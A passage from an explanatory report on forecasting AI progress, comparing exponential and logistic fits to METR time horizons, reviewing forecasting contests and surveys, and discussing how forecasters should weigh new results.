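| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% (turning point) | 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months |

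METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate, so a single new model could fit either curve even at the turning point. Only a series of models would reveal the slowdown, and by then the ceiling might be close. At this growth rate, a quantity at 10% of its ceiling reaches the turning point in about 13 months.

The same arithmetic makes the ceiling almost impossible to estimate early on. A curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling differs by less than 1% from one that has reached 0.1% of a ceiling ten times as high.

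### The claim that growth had already passed its turning point

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's publication. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

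The logistic curve fitted the 15 horizons much better than METR's exponential did. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison favours the logistic curve, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fair. They minimized the error in minutes, so the newest models had the most influence on the fit. A 10% miss on a horizon of 170 minutes is 17 minutes, while a forecast of zero for GPT-4 would have missed by only about 5 minutes. METR minimizes the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, and both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves.

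A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on METR's chart at the time, so the fitted ceiling must have been a little over 200 minutes. METR had already added a model above that level in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, though the confidence interval reached down to 110. Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the date on the paper. Even the lowest estimate in the table of analyses, 320 minutes, is well above the ceiling, although the change of task suite accounts for part of the gap.

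The idea behind the paper's second model has held up better. Ge and colleagues treat an AI model's horizon as the product of a base ability and a multiplier for reasoning, each following its own logistic curve. They estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. On this account, reasoning models sustained growth after gains from the earlier method had begun to flatten, and only another breakthrough of the same size could do so again.

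Their projection stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. METR's trend, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes, gives about 6 hours for that month. METR had published an estimate of nearly twice that for Opus 4.6 in February, so its long-run trend was probably also too slow. A turning point in mid-2026 would be hard to see yet, because Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the limit of what the old task suite could measure.

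METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and adds that small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second point is stronger, but it also makes a ceiling hard to rule out. Ge and colleagues were right that the forecasts are fragile, which is what they say they wanted to show. They say they did not aim to replace the forecasts with their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

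### Flattening predicted too early

Forecasters have often announced the end of a trend too soon. Scott Alexander collects examples in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). In countries where birth rates were falling, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected yearly additions of solar power to level off, but the additions kept rising. His third example is the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues.

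Alexander attributes the solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency. The agency presents them as scenarios of what would happen under stated government policies, not as forecasts. Governments later adopted stronger policies, which explains part of the error, but readers who treated the scenarios as forecasts would still have underestimated solar power year after year.

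Alexander chose cases in which people predicted flattening too early, so his examples can't show how often such predictions are wrong. Some trends do stop. He notes that the airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stalled at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow later that decade.

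Alexander recommends Lindy's law as a default for trends whose causes nobody understands. Under this law, a trend that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T, and the probability that it ends within the next s years is s/(T + s). He dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

This result is as sensitive to the starting date as METR's doubling time is. If the faster growth since 2024 is a separate trend, it is about three years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/5, or 40%. A person can therefore be fairly confident that AI will keep improving, but much less confident that it will do so at the present rate.

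Alexander mainly argues that anyone who predicts a ceiling should explain what causes it. For example, an engineer could calculate an engine's top speed, and an epidemiologist can count the people still susceptible to a disease. For AI, a forecaster would have to estimate how long companies can keep adding data centers and finding better algorithms. The demand is fair, but it also applies to anyone who projects the trend for another five years, because that projection depends on those inputs continuing to grow.

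### Comparing curves on later data

How well a curve predicts results that were not used to fit it is a better test than how well it fits. Epoch AI ran such a test on eight curves in April 2026. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the error on later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process until none were left to predict. The main score was the average error over the following six months. An unnecessary parameter usually makes a curve's predictions worse in this kind of test, even though it never worsens the fit to data already seen.

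Epoch tested curves ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves did almost as well. Dropping a single observation could change the order of the best curves, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

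Epoch's test is good evidence that growth sped up after 2023, but none of its eight curves has a ceiling, so it cannot show whether a logistic curve would have predicted later models better. The test also covers only six months, in which the horizon doubles just once or twice. Curves that differ enormously after three years can give nearly the same forecast for the next model.

### The choice of unit

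METR's formula has the same structure as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with log h in place of the model's ability and log t in place of the question's difficulty. METR's measure of ability is therefore the logarithm of the time horizon. That logarithm grows roughly linearly, as the ECI does, and the curve becomes exponential only when METR converts it back into hours.

How time horizons are converted into ability greatly changes how large a single advance seems. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures, and Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes soon afterwards. That update added more ability than all earlier AI progress combined if ability is proportional to the horizon, but about 15% of the progress since GPT-4 if ability is proportional to the horizon's logarithm.

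Neither scale is uniquely correct. Hours are a familiar unit, but doubling a task's length does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount, as Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that success on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted. Another reasonable curve would keep most models in the same order but change those distances. The claim that AI is "twice as capable" as last year is therefore ambiguous without a stated measure.

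Money and computing power don't have this problem, because a dollar or an arithmetic operation is the same size at every point on the scale. Dates don't have it either, because the month in which a model first completes a particular kind of task is the same on any scale. But the date depends on the kind of task. In October 2026, according to OpenAI, its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

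### A random walk with drift

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how fast the error of a trend forecast should grow in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They described the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The effect of each shock persists, so after a year in which the cost falls unusually far, every later forecast starts from a lower cost.

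To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates μ from the last m years and adds it τ times to the latest value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks add σ² to the variance of the error each year, or σ²τ in total. The estimate of μ also has an error, with variance σ²/m, and the forecast repeats that same error every year, so it contributes σ²τ²/m. The total is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For short forecasts, the shocks dominate. Once someone forecasts further ahead than the length of the record, the error in the growth rate dominates.

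Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the historical costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. For each past date, they forecast later costs from the previous five years of data and compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors grew somewhat faster than the simple formula predicts because a technology's shocks were correlated from one year to the next. After allowing for this, they found that one distribution described the errors of very different technologies well. But they selected technologies that had clearly improved, so the test is weaker evidence of how often progress stops altogether.

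The formula also works for time horizons if they are measured in doublings. METR's long-run trend is 1.9 doublings a year and its trend since 2024 is 4.1, so a σ of one doubling a year is a plausible guess. The table gives the factor by which the true value would typically (one standard deviation) be above or below the forecast.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
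| 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 18 |

About a third of outcomes would fall outside even these ranges. If two years of data gave a forecast of 100 hours three years ahead, the range would be about 15 to 670 hours. A short record reflects the latest pace more closely, but it makes long forecasts much less certain. The table understates the uncertainty for AI because it leaves out measurement error and assumes that the underlying growth rate stays the same.

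### Money, power and chips

Revenue growth will have to slow before the other trends do. If Anthropic's run rate of about $46 billion kept growing 14-fold a year, it would exceed annual world economic output, about $120 trillion, within three years. Even at tenfold growth a year, it would pass that level in less than three and a half years.

Compute grows more slowly, but the total spent on it rises each year. If a company's compute grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 40% more computation than the year before, its spending has to grow 2.5-fold a year, or almost 40-fold over four years. If the company stops raising its budget, its compute still grows by 40% a year, but it takes about 25 months to double instead of less than seven.

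The effect on capability depends on whether better algorithms can make up for the missing compute. joelbkr, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin built a simple model in which they cannot, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. If the time horizon depends on compute in this way and now doubles every four months, the slowdown in the example would stretch its doubling time to about 15 months. joelbkr thinks this assumption may be too strong, since some research needs little compute and AI models could do more of the work. He now expects models to become remarkably capable before any compute slowdown matters.

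Physical limits seem further away than financial ones. In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be technically feasible by 2030. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which implies growth of about fourfold a year. Electric power and the supply of advanced chips were the tightest constraints. Companies would still have to decide that the result was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

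The curves could also bend upwards for a while. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. METR estimated the acceleration at roughly twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that the index it used for this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment.

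## How forecasts have compared with what happened

Forecasters who extended existing trends have predicted AI benchmark scores fairly accurately, and most of their larger errors were underestimates. Forecasts of economic effects have been less accurate, and nobody can yet score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Some of the best-known forecasts predicted faster progress than actually occurred.

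### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Of the other two, one tests whether models can recognize videos, and the other whether they can recognize images altered to fool them. Steinhardt evaluated the first year's forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

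| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The only score that was below the forecast, on altered images, measures a model's robustness rather than its capability.

Forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by 30 June 2022. On that day, Google published a score of 50.3% for its Minerva model, up from the previous record of about 7%. Had Google published a day later, the forecast would have been too high. It is fairer to measure the error by when forecasters expected such a score, since they had not expected one above 50% until 2025.

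Extrapolating from earlier MATH scores would not have helped either. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Rising from 6.9% to 50.3% multiplies the odds of success nearly 14-fold, but the first doubling of the odds adds only about 6 percentage points.

Hypermind's average payout was about $80 per benchmark, which gave participants little reason to work hard, and its software limited how wide a range they could enter. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of their forecast.

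Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results on MATH and MMLU both fell well inside his range. The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted too low a score on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

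Besides looking at overall trends, he listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompts and more training data, and estimated what each would add. For MATH he found a gain of 14 percentage points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. He had forgotten that developers train larger models on more data. Two questions are too few to show that this method is better, but they show that a forecaster can use trends and still examine the individual case.

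### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on those questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

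Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts had given a 21% chance that models would score as high as they did on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 44% on QuALITY, a reading test. Superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general.

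The institute now runs a regular panel. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

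The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon rest on more data. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Naam later gave a figure of 4 hours for the same model, which is above all three medians but may reflect a different version of METR's analysis.

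The experts' forecast was close to an extrapolation of the wrong trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's original estimate for the period since 2019. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours.

The same experts gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only one and a quarter doublings, or about nine months at the pace the experts' first answer implied. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or doubted that METR could still measure it; otherwise their two answers are inconsistent. Asking for a date made people more accurate in Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment, but here it produced the more cautious forecast.

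### Forecasts for the end of 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows the main results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
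|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

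On the first five questions, the median forecaster was nearly right twice, too high once and too low twice. The forecasts for SWE-bench and OSWorld missed by 7 and 13 percentage points, but both were off by a factor of about 1.75 in the odds of success.

Of the benchmarks, Cybench had the least accurate forecasts. Epoch read explanations written by a few dozen participants and found two likely causes. Some participants argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because of the attention. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning about the specifics of a case did worse than extrapolating, but Epoch had only a small number of comments and interpreted them after it knew the result.

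By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue.

### A forecast that looked too low within two months

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. She expected the longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and growth at the rate seen since 2019 would have raised it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast slightly more because growth might have sped up.

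Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that her forecast was already much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. Because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, she gave the 12-hour estimate less weight than the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably.

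METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score Cotra's original forecast accurately. Her revised guess is even harder to check. Cotra also argues that very long projects usually consist of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If so, a model that handles two-week tasks might manage much longer projects with good planning, and measured horizons would suddenly rise faster than before.

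Her January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has done better. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, and two newer models have since scored higher.

Cotra's forecast for the index implied faster progress than the one for the time horizon. By the rule of thumb Naam cites, 15 points on the index correspond to three doublings of the 80% horizon. Three doublings of a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would give about 39 hours, but Cotra forecast 24. Cotra had extended the recent trend for the index but stayed close to the slower long-run trend for the time horizon.

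### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and becoming far more capable than people soon afterwards. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, graded the scenario's early predictions, it found that progress had run at about 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen eight to thirteen months late.

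That is a small error for such a dramatic forecast, but the grade covers only the early part of the scenario, which mostly continues existing trends. The later events depend on AI speeding up its own development, and progress at 70% of the expected pace in the first year doesn't show whether that will happen. A reader of the grading also questioned its benchmarks, citing METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. When METR used the maintainers' judgments instead of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8.

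The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made them slightly earlier. The update combines forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and gives uplift the most weight. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the group finds it easier to say what level of uplift would amount to automated coding.

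In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In his 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. He also called it a weak criterion, because writing 90% of the code is very different from doing 90% of a software engineer's work.

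The distinction is sound. If engineers write as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of their work. But his original statement was not limited to Anthropic, and it was wrong for the industry as a whole. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated in *Science* that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. In February 2026, five months after the deadline, Google's finance chief said AI wrote about half of her company's code. Anthropic itself reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, so even the claim about Anthropic depends on how the code is counted.

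### Revenue and economic growth

In the AI Digest survey, revenue was almost twice the median forecast, which Epoch found the most striking result. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the higher starting point, threefold growth would have given only about $19 billion.

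The same people made errors in both directions when forecasting real-world effects. They expected three times as much public concern about technology as polls later found, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch suggests that forecasters did not have as much good data to extrapolate from for these effects as they had for benchmarks.

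Forecasts for the whole economy are much more cautious. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The median person in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

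The researchers also described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked what would follow from each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. Under this scenario, economists forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year, and experts overall forecast about 4%. The economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

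These answers could come from a bias like the one Meikle studied. People may accept the premise of fast growth but hesitate to accept its consequences, or they may start from a number that sounds reasonable for an economy and adjust it too little. This explanation is more plausible because forecasters who knew a lot about AI underestimated its revenue even a year ahead.

The respondents may instead have understood AI's capabilities and expected businesses to adopt it slowly. Economists cited past technologies, the time that adoption takes, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. The gain from automating a given share of work is also limited. If AI did a fifth of all work for free and the people who had done it moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. The economists' 3.5% is 1.5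 points above the official medium-run forecast, which would correspond to AI taking over about a seventh of all work each decade.

A seventh is far less than what AI could do in the rapid scenario, so the forecast is reasonable only if adoption lags far behind capability. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. They found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Fast revenue growth doesn't resolve that disagreement, because the $30.4 billion run rate that surprised forecasters equals only about 0.1% of US economic output.

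The scenarios may also have influenced the answers. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which uses similar scenarios, because even its slowest one describes something close to human-level AI. In the Chicago study, "slow" progress includes AI that handles half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Someone who expects less than that has no scenario to choose that fits, so the survey may overstate how much progress people expect. If it does, the gap between their views on AI and on growth is smaller than it appears.

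### Dates for general AI

Forecasting benchmark scores requires knowing only how fast AI is improving, but forecasting when AI will reach human level also requires knowing what level it has to reach. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" therefore extrapolated computing power and compared it with estimates of what a human-level system would require. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger models would drive the AI boom, but finds the report's central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible.

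The required level can also seem to rise as AI improves. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written after GPT-4's release, compares general AI with self-driving cars, where each success revealed more work. Engineers couldn't discover that windblown rubbish was a problem until their cars could stay in lane, and they met few emergency vehicles until the cars had driven many miles. The essay gives this as a reason to expect general AI in decades rather than years. It also says language models can only do tasks that take a few minutes and need no revision. That is no longer true, so some of the remaining obstacles were smaller than they looked.

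On Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. A date like this can move later even if forecasters have not lost confidence. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving every month and an even chance of arriving within two years. If a year passes without it, it still has an even chance of arriving in the next two years, so the median date moves a year later although nobody has learned anything about the pace of progress. To meet the question's unusual conditions, a single system must pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The date may therefore also depend on whether anyone tests one system on all four.

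The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, which implies a roughly 40% chance by that year. The 22-year gap between 2028 and 2050 is therefore partly due to the different definitions.

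Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, a prediction that will soon be easier to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* put the chance of this happening by then at around 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for more precision and earlier milestones. Without such milestones, nobody can show that a forecast is off course until its final date arrives.

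In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the following year about as accurately as those who expected them later. We therefore can't yet use one-year accuracy to judge whose long-range dates to trust.

### Which forecasts people remember

People remember bold forecasts that came true and forget most of the others. If 1,000 people each make a different prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about 50 will be right and may look unusually perceptive. Amodei's story of following a line on a graph is weak evidence for the same reason, since few interviewers would have asked about it if Anthropic's revenue had stalled. Famous failures aren't a fair sample either. The 90% forecast attracted attention because it was extreme and came from the head of an AI company.

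Complete forecasting records are more informative than partial ones. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, an accuracy of 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. The report did better at predicting what AI companies would build than what governments and investors would do within a year. It avoids safe predictions, so its score cannot be compared directly with the score of a forecaster who predicts easier events.

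Even a complete list of forecasting questions can give a misleading picture of accuracy while some remain open. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, published in July 2021, found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Minerva's result on MATH came less than a year later.

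## Reacting to each result or planning on the trend

Extending a trend has worked fairly well for forecasts about a year ahead, but decision-makers also need to know how much to change a plan when a new result falls above or below the trend. A company using a reactive rule follows the latest result, so it expands its AI plans after an impressive model and cuts them after a disappointing one. A company using a trend rule bases its plans on a line fitted to many results and revises that line slowly.

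### One weight between the two rules

The two rules are ends of a single scale. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes the ends for a quantity that does not steadily grow. At one end, a forecaster expects the next value to equal the average of everything so far. At the other, she expects it to equal the latest value and ignores all earlier history. Exponential smoothing covers the range between them with one weight, α:

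new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest result − old forecast)

With α at 1, the forecast jumps to the latest result. With α at 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way there.

Milton Friedman used this formula in 1956 to describe how consumers predict their income, but justified it only informally. As QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains, John Muth worked backwards in 1960 to find out when the formula gives the best forecast. It does so when the true value drifts at random and each measurement adds independent noise. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, then gives the best weight:

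α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

Here c is the typical size of a real change between two results, and n is the typical noise in one result.

| Noise compared with real change | Best weight | Share of a lasting change absorbed after four results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as large | 0.18 | 55% |
| twice as large | 0.39 | 86% |
| equal | 0.62 | 98% |
| a quarter as large | 0.94 | nearly 100% |

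Giving each new result a low weight protects the forecast from noise, but makes it slow to adjust when something really has changed. If results are very noisy, even the best forecaster will have made only about half of the adjustment after four results.

Forecasting a growing quantity takes two weights, which set how much a new result changes the estimates of its level and its growth rate. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, and one quarter's model is one doubling above the trend. A forecaster who gives the surprise full weight in both estimates raises the current level by one doubling and the growth rate by one doubling a quarter. Her forecast for two years later rises by nine doublings, or 512-fold. With a weight of 0.5 on the level and 0.2 on the growth rate, she raises the level by 0.5 doublings and the growth rate by 0.1 doublings a quarter, which is 0.2 of the change in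 level. Her forecast then rises by 1.3 doublings, or about 2.5-fold.

If the next model instead shows no improvement, the first forecaster concludes that growth has stopped and expects the same level two years later. The second cuts her forecast roughly in half.

Cotra's revision in early 2026 lies between these examples. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a little more than twice what her January forecast implied for that month. She raised her year-end forecast more than fourfold, from 24 hours to over 100, so she must have raised her expected growth rate as well as her estimate of the current level.

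### What a few quarters of results can show

Suppose a capability grows either 8-fold a year, doubling every 4 months, or 3-fold a year, doubling every 7.6 months. One new record model appears each quarter, typically above or below the trend line by a factor of 1.5. That much scatter is plausible because METR's 95% confidence intervals often extend a factor of two either way, which implies a typical measurement error of a factor of about 1.4. Suppose also that the forecaster knows the starting level exactly and that the models' deviations from the line are independent.

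After one quarter, the fast line predicts that the capability will have grown 1.68-fold, and the slow line predicts 1.32-fold. These predictions differ by a factor of only 1.28, which is less than the scatter. The table shows how strongly the results typically support the true growth rate over the other one.

| Quarter | Gap between the lines | Typical odds from this result alone | Typical odds from all results so far | Chance that all results so far favour the wrong rate |
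|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 times | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.63 times | 2.1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 2.09 times | 5 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 13% |
| 4 | 2.67 times | 19 to 1 | 240 to 1 | 5% |

The odds come from squaring each quarter's gap, measured in logarithms, dividing by twice the squared scatter, and raising e to the result. Because this gap doubles between the first and second quarters, the exponent quadruples. A forecaster therefore learns almost nothing from the first result, while the fourth alone gives odds of about 20 to 1.

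The forecaster multiplies these odds by the odds they started with. Someone who thought fast growth had a 20% chance would raise that to only 23% after one typical quarter of fast growth, but to 76% after three.

The odds depend heavily on knowing the starting level. If the forecaster has to estimate it from a single earlier model with the same scatter, the odds after four quarters are about 6 to 1 instead of 240 to 1, and she needs a fifth quarter to reach 25 to 1. Errors that several models share also weaken the evidence. For example, if companies start training on tasks that resemble the test, several results in a row can lie above the line for the same reason.

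### The weights people actually use

People adjust the weight they give each new result too little to suit the situation. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011), Mirko Kremer, Brent Moritz and Enno Siemsen asked participants to forecast demand from past figures and varied the noise and the size of the lasting changes in demand. In *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (2023), Katok, Hyndman and colleagues repeated two of the six conditions online with 135 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 139 at the University of Michigan.

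| Condition | Best weight | Original study | Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise only, no lasting changes | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| lasting changes four times as large as the noise | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

When there were no lasting changes, the original participants overreacted to new results, giving them the weight that would suit changes half as large as the noise. When the changes were four times as large as the noise, they underreacted, using a weight suited to changes only 1.3 times as large as the noise. Kremer and his colleagues found that these misjudgments reduced accuracy more in stable conditions than in unstable ones.

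Massey and Wu (2005) called this pattern system neglect in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. People respond mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to features of the process that produced it, such as how noisy it is and how often it changes.

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) measured the overreaction more directly in *Overreaction in Expectations*. They showed 207 people 40 values of a random process, then had them forecast the next values for 40 rounds and paid them for accuracy. They controlled how much of any deviation from the average carried over into the next value.

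| Share that really carried over | Share implied by people's forecasts |
|---|---|
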